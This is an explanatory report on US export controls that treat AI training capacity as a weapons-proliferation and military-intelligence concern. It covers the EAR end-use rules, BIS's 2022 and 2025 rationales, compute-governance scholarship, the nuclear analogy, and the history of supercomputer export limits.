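# AI training capacity as a proliferation concern: weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and export controls

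## What are WMD and military-intelligence end uses, and where do AI models come in?

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can leave the country or change hands abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used them to restrict the chips, data centres and services that companies use to train artificial-intelligence (AI) models, especially when the customer is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civil and military uses. It imposed the AI restrictions partly out of concern about proliferation, since trained models could help a foreign state build weapons of mass destruction (WMD) or could serve its military intelligence.

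On 13 May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. In it, BIS "determined" that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" WMD and military-intelligence end uses in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS gave no evidence for this determination in the statement and set no minimum model size for its concern to apply.

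Controls on weapons programmes mostly cover items that end up in a weapon or in the factory that makes it, such as valves, furnaces and guidance units. In the May 2025 statement, the activity that triggers the rules is training a model. The chips used for training never enter a weapon, and the customer may never handle them. Training produces a file of numerical weights, which may or may not help someone build a weapon.

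### How export control works

BIS's rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item "subject to the EAR" stays under US jurisdiction wherever it is. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), counts more than a dozen further rules that extend this jurisdiction to goods made entirely abroad with US technology.

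The EAR restrict exports through list-based controls and end-use controls. For list-based controls, the Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical characteristics, and the exporter looks up whether a product needs a licence for a given destination. End-use controls, also called catch-all controls, apply whenever the exporter knows that an item will serve a forbidden use or user, even if the item is on no list.

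An American manufacturer can sell a plain steel pump that appears on no control list to a dairy abroad without a licence. The manufacturer needs a licence to sell the same pump if it knows that the buyer will install it in a plant that makes nerve agent. If the dairy buys the pump and two years later passes it on to a nerve-agent plant in the same country, the dairy needs a licence, because the EAR treat a change of end use or end user within one country as a "transfer (in-country)".

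A seller can violate list-based controls unknowingly, but violating most end-use controls requires "knowledge". The EAR have defined that word broadly since 1996. According to Morgan Lewis, it covers actual knowledge, reason to know and "an awareness of a high probability". Exporters also may not "self-blind", BIS's term for not asking. If a pump buyer claims to be a dairy but refuses to give a delivery address, the seller must resolve that warning sign before shipping. In July 2025 an exporter settled with BIS for a $140 million penalty in a case based on reason to know, the first of its kind according to Morgan Lewis.

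BIS can also tell exporters directly when they need a licence. Its Entity List names companies and organisations, and a seller who ships to one of them without the required licence breaks the rules even if the seller did not know of the listing. BIS can also send a single company what exporters call an is-informed letter, stating that a specified transaction now needs a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. If the pump is already at sea when the letter arrives, the shipment has to stop until BIS grants a licence. Not having received a letter does not excuse an exporter who had knowledge.

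The EAR also sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries that the State Department designates as under a US arms embargo. Ordinary trade with these countries can continue. A dairy in China can still buy a pump, for example, and Morgan Lewis note that no comprehensive US embargo covers technology sales to China. BIS removed Cambodia from the group in February 2026, after the State Department had lifted the embargo, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes Cambodia from U.S. arms embargoed country list* (2026). The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), published that November, still lists Cambodia among 24 countries. Without Cambodia, the list has 23, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

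### Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological end uses

Three sections of the EAR define what the May 2025 statement calls WMD end uses. Here are the first two as they stood in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Nuclear uses come first, in the eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*. An exporter needs a licence on knowing that an item will serve, "directly or indirectly", one of three kinds of activity:

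- work on nuclear explosive devices and their components, from research and design to testing and maintenance;
- work on reactors, fuel plants and similar facilities that are under no obligation to accept the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or that do not meet the obligation;
- work on the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, inspected or not: reprocessing of spent fuel, heavy-water production, isotope separation (which includes uranium enrichment) and the making of plutonium fuel.

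The section applies to every destination except a list of exempted countries.

For missiles, the eCFR's *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* covers the design, production, operation and repair of rockets and drones under two main tests. Under the range test, a licence is needed for any system that can fly at least 300 kilometres if the work takes place in or for a country in Group D:4, the group for missile concerns. Under the payload test, a licence is needed for a system of any range, anywhere in the world, if it is to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, except in the nuclear delivery programmes of the United States, the United Kingdom and France. An exporter to a D:4 country who cannot find out the system's range or purpose must still apply for a licence. Because payload is irrelevant under the range test, a space launcher or a reconnaissance drone can count in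 law as a "WMD end use" without carrying any weapon.

Chemical and biological weapons have the simplest rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* covers items, such as a pump, for the design, development, production, stockpiling, operation or maintenance of these weapons. It applies worldwide, with no exemption for friendly countries.

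All three definitions include design, so they already cover a computer used only to calculate how a warhead will behave, even with no AI involved. The May 2025 statement adds a less direct case, in which the computer is used to train a model and the model is then used, perhaps much later and on other machines, to support the end use.

### Military intelligence

Military intelligence is the newest of these categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in January 2021 through an interim rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. The rule now appears in *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* and has two parts.

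A "military-intelligence end user" is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. The section's examples include China's Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. A "military-intelligence end use" is the development, production, operation or upkeep of items that are meant to support such an organisation and are on the US Munitions List or in certain military categories of the Commerce Control List.

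For AI, the end-user part of the rule probably matters more than the end-use part. Software that translates intercepted telephone calls is not necessarily a munitions item, so the end-use definition may not cover it. But any item subject to the EAR needs a licence if it is going to the GRU, whatever its intended use, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

A neighbouring rule with a similar name, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers the armed forces in general, the national police, and government intelligence bodies that section 744.22 leaves out, such as civilian spy agencies. It also covers companies whose work supports military items. It applies to more users than section 744.22 but, for China, to a smaller range of goods.

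| Rule | Countries | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence (744.22) | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and Groups E:1 and E:2 (which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea) | Any item subject to the EAR |
| Military (744.21), first group | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Only items in a special supplement |
| Military (744.21), second group | Belarus, Russia | Any item subject to the EAR |

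For China, only the military-intelligence rule covers every item, which may be one reason why BIS referred in May 2025 to military intelligence rather than military use in general.

The policy statement and the regulation also cover different countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote of military-intelligence end uses in Group D:5 countries or Macau, but section 744.22 mentions neither. On Katten's list, about fourteen D:5 countries, including Iraq, Libya and Zimbabwe, are outside the military-intelligence rule. Cambodia is now outside D:5 but still under the rule, since KPMG reports that the military and military-intelligence restrictions on it continue. BIS's overview of these sections, as it stood in June 2026, left Belarus and Cambodia out of its summary of 744.22, though the section includes both. A policy statement cannot add countries to a regulation, so for a customer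 from Zimbabwe, only the WMD half of the statement has clear support in the regulation's text. In practice the difference is small, because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on both lists.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to widen this part of the rules. Congress gave it authority in December 2022 over Americans' dealings with foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", and BIS proposed broader restrictions in July 2024 in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*. The June 2026 overview still describes the older, narrower rules.

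Officials' examples do not always fit the legal categories. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025), guidance that BIS issued on the same day as the statement listed nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and "cognitive electronic warfare" as things that advanced chips could enable. The first two are WMD end uses, with the missiles qualifying under the range test. Cognitive electronic warfare, in which jamming and sensing equipment adapts automatically to an opponent's signals, looks like an ordinary military end use. It becomes a military-intelligence end use only when the equipment supports an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation.

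### Training, weights, inference and training compute

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or measurements as numbers and produces other numbers that stand for the next word, a label or the shape of a protein. Training makes the function useful. For a language model, the computer feeds in a passage, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, and measures how far the prediction was from the real text. It then calculates which small change to each adjustable number in the function would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Thousands of linked chips repeat this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks with answers that a program can check. The May 2025 statement defines training in a footnote as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimisation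 algorithms evaluate and improve its output. That wording seems to cover this further training as well as the initial training.

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights, and they are the only output of training. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, run it and train it further without the developer's consent or the chips originally used to train it.

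Running a finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one fragment at a time, with one pass through the function for each. A single answer takes far fewer chips than training does, but a service with millions of users, or a model that writes out long reasoning before it replies, can still use a great many. A weapons designer or an intelligence analyst would use the model at this stage. The May 2025 statement concerns only training, which may happen months or years before anyone puts the model to a forbidden use.

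Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models of the usual design, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

The six is the sum of the two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, that the model uses to make its prediction for each fragment, and the roughly four more needed to work out the corrections. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 500 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need about 18 days. Inference takes only the two operations per weight for each fragment, so an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The computation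 used for that one training run could instead produce about 45 billion such answers.

Training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model. The BIS rules measure a chip's speed separately, as total processing performance. Training compute does not indicate what a model was trained on, so a model trained on viral genomes and one trained on television scripts can have the same figure.

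## What is the argument for treating training capacity as a proliferation concern?

Officials and scholars have made the case in pieces, spread over several documents. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Capable AI models help people design weapons or do intelligence work.
2. A model's capability depends on its training compute.
3. Chips are bulky and countable, and few firms make them. Weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy at once.
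4. In some states, above all China, a seller cannot tell civil users from military ones.
5. A government that wants to keep such models from these states must therefore control the training capacity, before the model exists.

It is an empirical question whether models help weapons designers, whether training compute makes models capable, and whether chips are easier to control than weights. The claim about civil and military users is partly empirical, since it depends on how closely a country's companies and armed forces work together, but how much doubt about a buyer justifies refusing a sale is a policy judgement. The last step is also a policy judgement. Someone who accepts the other four can still reject it because they think the lost civil uses would outweigh the harm avoided, or that the state would find the computing power elsewhere.

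The argument also uses "capable" to mean both scoring well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and being useful for military work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper that argues for strict control of AI chips, cites a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. But a model can do well on benchmarks without being of any use to a weapons programme, so the argument holds only if both kinds of capability rise together. This seems likely for analysing thousands of intercepted messages, which mostly takes general language ability. It is less obvious for designing warheads, which involves specialised physics programs and secret test data.

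### What BIS argued in 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS (2022) explained in the rule's preamble that China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence (intercepting communications and other signals). It said China was also using them to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens.

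The part of the 2022 text about weapons mostly concerns simulation. BIS wrote of the computing needed "to model nuclear explosions", which a program can do by solving physics equations, without a trained model. The text links AI chiefly to military systems and surveillance. BIS therefore had a WMD reason for restricting computing power in general, but it had not yet singled out model training as a WMD concern, which it did in May 2025.

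BIS supported the claim that sellers cannot tell civil users from military ones by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and business. BIS wrote that this policy "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". BIS's existing controls on Americans' work for foreign weapons programmes generally depended on whether those Americans knew the end use. BIS therefore began to require Americans to get a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they cannot determine what the chips are for.

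As evidence, BIS cited 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including four that it linked to supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It also quoted a US intelligence assessment from April 2021 that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. But the listings record American suspicions and the stockpile forecast is about the number of warheads, so neither shows how much the chips would improve a Chinese weapon. Proliferation was also only one of BIS's reasons, and BIS placed the chips under "Regional Stability", separate from the EAR's nuclear and missile controls.

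### What BIS argued in 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the case much more fully in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended licensing requirements worldwide, with exceptions, and covered the weights of the most advanced closed models as well as chips.

In the preamble, BIS wrote that "experts from across the U.S. government have determined" that improving models "will enable malicious actors" to threaten US security. Its example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could let non-experts make weapons cheaply by giving them instructions and helping them troubleshoot.

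BIS was more careful about training compute, writing that AI progress had resulted "partly" from more computing power and data, and that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips. It considered model weights valuable because the designs and code of models are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas training new weights may be much harder. BIS also no longer limited its doubts about buyers to those in countries of concern. It wrote that there is some risk of theft or diversion even when an approved company in an allied country buys the chips, and cited open-source reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

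BIS cited two assessments from 2024 for the claim about weapons. In one, according to BIS, the Director of National Intelligence judged that AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop WMD. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) mentions "new chemical weapons" in one clause of its passage on AI, next to deepfakes and computer viruses, as a possible unintended consequence. Its passage on biological weapons names bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing as dual-use technologies that could enable new threats, but does not name AI models. The office was more definite about surveillance and conventional forces, writing that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons platforms".

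The concern does come from the assessment, however. Taylor (2024), who covered the assessment for the American Institute of Physics, also read it as warning that AI and biotechnology could widen access to WMD. BIS's summary is just firmer than the assessment's passages on AI and on biological weapons.

In the other assessment, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping people plan and carry out attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) adds that access to laboratories was still a hurdle, although "cloud labs" could allow someone to develop weapon components unnoticed. It also says that AI could help defenders. Mary Ellen Callahan of the department's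 WMD office was more definite in an interview, GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors".

That models lower barriers for non-experts is an odd reason to restrict China's access to chips. A terrorist group that wants a chemistry tutor will use a model that someone else has trained, because it could not afford to train one. China has plenty of chemists and biologists, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that China, like Russia, Iran and North Korea, probably already has the capability to produce and use pathogens and toxins. These assessments support a control on China's training capacity only if models also help experts or if models trained in China will reach people who lack expertise. Both may be true, but BIS argued for neither in its passage on weapons.

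BIS said it had spent a year consulting the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. Any classified material they contributed is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts who "have determined" that there is a danger had strong evidence or only a plausible worry.

Officials also wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, an aim that does not depend on weapons. In the press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. He also spoke of a duty to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". A government with this aim has a reason to hold back chips even if no model ever helps a weapons designer. Having this second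 aim makes the policy harder to refute, but also makes it harder to know how much of the policy rests on proliferation.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it kept the aim of denying adversaries critical American AI technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the same document extended the controls to remote access by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity as a service was outside the EAR, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But if the concern is training capacity, it makes little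 difference whether a Chinese company owns the chips or rents them in Malaysia.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Scholars call the use of computing power as a regulatory lever "compute governance". In the standard account, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the inputs to AI on four properties and add the trained model itself. They give these ratings:

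| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Computing power is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields and need permits and power contracts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023. They concede that a state could build a data centre underground, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models its owner trains there.

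Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can cut off a user, if necessary by unplugging the machine. Two users also cannot have the same computing time. By contrast, anyone can use a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Measuring computing power mostly means counting chips and reading their specifications. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one company in Taiwan, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. But Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the dominance of so few firms in chipmaking is coming to an end.

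Sastry and colleagues rate trained models "medium" for excludability, since a developer can guard its weights, and "high" for concentration, since only a few dozen organisations develop the leading models. But if a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, a regulator would struggle to find a single running copy, because it uses so little computing power. This is their main argument for acting during development, when the model still needs a large cluster.

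They call compute controls a blunt tool, far upstream of the harm, and would reserve them for risks where penalties after the fact are inadequate, for example because no one could compensate for the damage. They say that catastrophic and national security risks are often of this kind. A biological weapon clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a foreign intelligence service translating intercepted calls faster does, even though BIS puts military intelligence and WMD in one sentence.

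Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that such controls have limits. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of capability each year, so a control can delay a state but probably not stop it for good. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. In their view, compute governance works best when the danger comes from a few very large general models. If the models that matter for weapons turn out to be small and specialised, states could train them without much compute, and the proliferation argument would not hold for those models.

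*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes the argument furthest towards a treaty. Belfield, who also co-authored Sastry et al., describes the export controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. The United States began it largely alone, and chipmaking allies joined later. Belfield notes that a state cannot simply stockpile chips and leave the market, because each generation soon becomes outdated. The regime would also leave most of the electronics trade unaffected, since he and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is this advanced.

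He proposes turning the regime into a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Only countries that accepted safety standards and monitoring could import the chips. He admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, could look like an unfair division between haves and have-nots, and might antagonise China. He also assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and says the case would be much weaker otherwise.

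### Are chips like enriched uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the comparison most strongly, aiming to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It says compute determines a model's capabilities much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. Both chips and enriched uranium are physical goods that take expensive, specialised plants to make. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because Belfield counts only one to three manufacturers at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees.

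Sastry and colleagues draw a more exact parallel, in which a chip processes data much as a centrifuge enriches uranium, the data centre corresponds to the enrichment plant, and the trained model corresponds to the enriched material. Although the two cases still differ, this comparison holds better because an enrichment plant, like a data centre, has more than one use and can supply either a power station or a bomb.

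Highly enriched uranium has far fewer uses than chips do, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it or plutonium. Nuclear weapons don't require large AI models, since every existing arsenal predates today's. An inspector who measures the enrichment of a uranium sample learns a good deal about what its owner could do with it, but would learn nothing about a model's purpose from the amount of compute used to train it. Port detectors that can pick up nuclear material do not find chips, because chips are not radioactive.

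Leaks also have different consequences for nuclear weapons and AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that stolen or published bomb designs have often not been enough for a weapons programme, because it still has to obtain the fissile material. Someone who downloads a model's weights, however, does not have to train it. Controlling fissile material can therefore still be effective after secrets leak, but chip controls are much less useful for restricting a model whose weights are public.

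Nuclear controls also include a way to check on buyers. Under the NPT, a state can import nuclear material for power stations if it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Data centres have no such inspectorate. Ansari argues that the American chip controls depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use the chips and detect when chips are diverted, but provide no way to do either. Without inspections, a supplier can do little except refuse to sell to a buyer it doubts.

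The comparison can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarship, finds that scholars use the analogy for several purposes that don't depend on similarity, and that differences between the two fields can be instructive. Someone designing chip inspections can learn from the early disputes over nuclear inspections even if chips are nothing like uranium. But the differences directly weaken any argument that a government should restrict chips because they resemble uranium.

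### Does a controlled item have to be necessary?

Defenders of the controls have a good reply to the objection that weapons programmes can do without AI chips. It is enough that the chips would help, because controls on dual-use goods have never required an item to be necessary. An American pump manufacturer needs a licence to supply a nerve-agent plant even if the plant could buy its pumps elsewhere. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, Congress asked for controls on core technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat". In 2022 BIS likewise wrote of chips that "could contribute to WMD applications".

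But the rule on the pump applies only if the seller knows where the pump is going, so it doesn't affect ordinary dairies. A licence requirement for all advanced chips going to China applies to hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. The same passage of the 2018 act says that controls should be "tailored", and in 2025 BIS accepted that it had to weigh security against the economic and social benefits of foreign access. The case for controls therefore depends on how much a model would help a weapons programme. If it only saved an experienced warhead team a few weeks of work, that would be a weak reason to withhold chips from a whole country's hospitals and universities, but the reason would be much stronger if it let a state build a reliable weapon without a test explosion.

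## What does computing power contribute to nuclear weapons and missiles?

American officials worried about foreign weapons designers using American computers long before anyone trained a large AI model. From the Cold War into the 2000s, the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers, partly because they can simulate nuclear explosions. Officials never settled how much computing power a weapons programme needs, and ordinary computers kept reaching the limits officials set.

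### How ordinary computers overtook the limits

Export controls on supercomputers were simple at first because only a few of the machines existed and American firms made almost all of them, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate their sales to third countries.

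By the 1990s officials expressed the limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure is a computer's peak speed on paper, so a machine rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations a second. Exporters needed a licence above a certain rating, which depended on the destination. For China and Russia, these were the main changes:

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
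|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military and weapons users, 7,000 for everyone else |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, mainly because faster machines had become ordinary products. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell any of them to a Chinese military user. Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the 2002 increase. One Itanium had a rating of 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 processors had a rating of 190,000, which was exactly the new limit.

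Buyers could also link many unrestricted machines into a cluster, and the rating of a single machine did not capture their combined power. MTOPS also did not reflect how fast a computer fetches data from memory or passes it between processors, although many programs spend much of their time on these tasks. By 2001 Congress's auditors, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, had recommended dropping the measure. Its defenders replied that an imperfect measure was better than none.

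Senator Thad Cochran told the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services that President Clinton's October 1995 decision to relax controls, which led to the 1996 limits, had cut individual supercomputer licences by almost 90%. The government based such decisions largely on what buyers could get anyway. In about 1999, the agency that is now the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that military applications existed at many levels of performance, and that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between them.

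### Which weapons work needed such machines?

The Commerce and Defense Departments paid for a study of this question. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer argued that controls on computers can be effective only if three things are true:

- Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, and without them nobody can solve these problems, or only in a severely degraded form.
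- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
- The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

The study concluded that export controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". Computing had many military applications, but it was increasingly difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue successfully, and that would suffer badly without a level of computing the United States could still control. The study became much of the basis for the 1999 changes, according to its publication page at Georgia Tech.

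The same test is useful for AI chips. They meet its controllability condition better than the computers of 1998 did, because so few firms can make them. The importance condition is harder to meet in the nuclear case, because it requires identifying a weapons problem that a state can solve well only with a large trained model.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, looked for the evidence behind export controls on supercomputers. Its report *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not identified how countries of concern might use the computers or what performance they would need. Officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information on how specific countries would use them for missile, chemical, biological or conventional weapons.

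The Commerce Department objected that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, because many military programs ran well enough on computers whose export nobody could control. When GAO asked for supporting research, Commerce cited only one study, from 1995. GAO also replied that US law does not require a choke point before the government may control a dual-use export. Defenders of the AI chip controls take the same position today.

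Congress was more alarmed, and in 1998 the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of American technology to China. A declassified version of its report came out in May 1999. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary, the committee found that Chinese buyers had got round the computer controls, had combined weaker machines into more powerful ones, and were using some for military purposes. It also found that the blurred line between private and state-owned companies made it hard to check who was using a computer. The committee wanted the intelligence agencies to assess the threat from computer exports to China every year, and it wanted proper inspections of end users.

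Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) disputed the Cox Committee report's treatment of Chinese politics and its allegations that China had stolen nuclear weapons information. The Clinton administration agreed that computer sales to China should be for commercial use only, but announced another increase in the export limits two months after the report came out.

### What simulation does for a state with test data

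A physics simulation divides an object into small cells and gives each one values such as temperature, pressure and speed. The program uses the laws of physics to update every cell's values over a tiny interval of time, and repeats this many times. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation produces eight times as many cells, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Scientists can therefore always find a use for a faster computer, which is probably one reason officials could not find a natural place for the limit.

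Speed alone can matter greatly. In the late 1980s, American officials argued over whether to let Cray sell a supercomputer to the Technion, an Israeli technical university. The machine would do in one month calculations that had taken eight years, according to a Technion brochure cited in *Designing the Third World Bomb*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against proliferation. The group objected to the sale because American officials had linked the university's physicists to Israel's nuclear weapons complex.

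Designers can check a simulation's results only against real measurements. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that simulations of nuclear explosions rely on data and programs that come partly from actual tests. Few countries have carried out such tests, and those that have keep the results secret. A state that has the computer but not the data can produce a detailed simulation, but it has little reason to trust the results.

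For a state that has test data, simulation has two main uses, one of which is maintaining old warheads, whose materials change with age. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and has since relied on what its laboratories call stockpile stewardship. In *Science Based Stockpile*, the JASON group of scientific advisers explained that, without tests, knowledge of how warheads age would come from new laboratory experiments and from simulations checked against past data.

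The other use is changing a design without testing the result. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that advanced computing can reduce or eliminate the tests a country needs, and that this also helps it conceal its progress, since there is no explosion to detect. They quote a proliferation expert who thought supercomputers could help China build smaller and more efficient warheads, so that one missile could carry several.

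In June 1998 the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, finished a study of how much various countries' nuclear weapons programs would gain from computing power. According to GAO, the department concluded that the gain depends on how complex the weapon is and, "even more importantly", on whether good test data are available. It expected the largest effect in China, particularly under a ban on all nuclear testing. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear devices that May, and the results might help them make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so much, though computers could add to its confidence in its existing weapons.

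The benefit therefore seems to be greatest for a state that has run enough nuclear tests to check its computer programs but not enough to do without them. China fits this description well, which is the strongest nuclear argument for restricting computing power there. However, the study is old, and the computers it considered are much slower than a single modern chip.

### A first weapon needs little computing

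The Department of Energy expected a state without nuclear weapons, by contrast, to be able to build only rudimentary weapons of fairly simple design. It considered the personal computers of 1998 adequate for this.

The designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson point out. They also repeat a claim that a single Intel 486, a common desktop chip of the early 1990s, has more computing power than American scientists had when they developed the bomb. A new nuclear state is more likely to be held back by a lack of fissile material than by a lack of computing power, since a faster computer does not replace the plants that make the material. A computer could still help engineers design or run such a plant, and that work is itself a nuclear end use under the EAR in many cases, but ordinary engineering software can do much of it.

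Missile design depends less on secret data than nuclear weapon design does. Engineers simulate the airflow around a missile and the heating of its surface, and they can check the results in wind tunnels and flight tests, which no treaty bans. Simulation replaces some of these expensive tests. It probably helps most with hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, because few wind tunnels can reproduce those conditions for long. But advanced aerodynamic design does not always require an exceptional computer. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, well below what a home computer could do a decade later.

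### Simulation and AI training need different arithmetic

Almost everything described so far is simulation, which uses different arithmetic from AI training. Physics programs mostly store each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits. AI developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which give two to four digits at best. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 comes to 2,048, because the format has no room for the last digit.

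A simulation run at low precision would soon go wrong, since it adds up a very large number of very small changes. AI training can tolerate the rounding because each correction to a model's weights is only an estimate from a sample of text. A small rounding error makes little difference to that estimate, and later corrections can make up for it. Developers keep a few running totals at higher precision and do the rest of the arithmetic at low precision.

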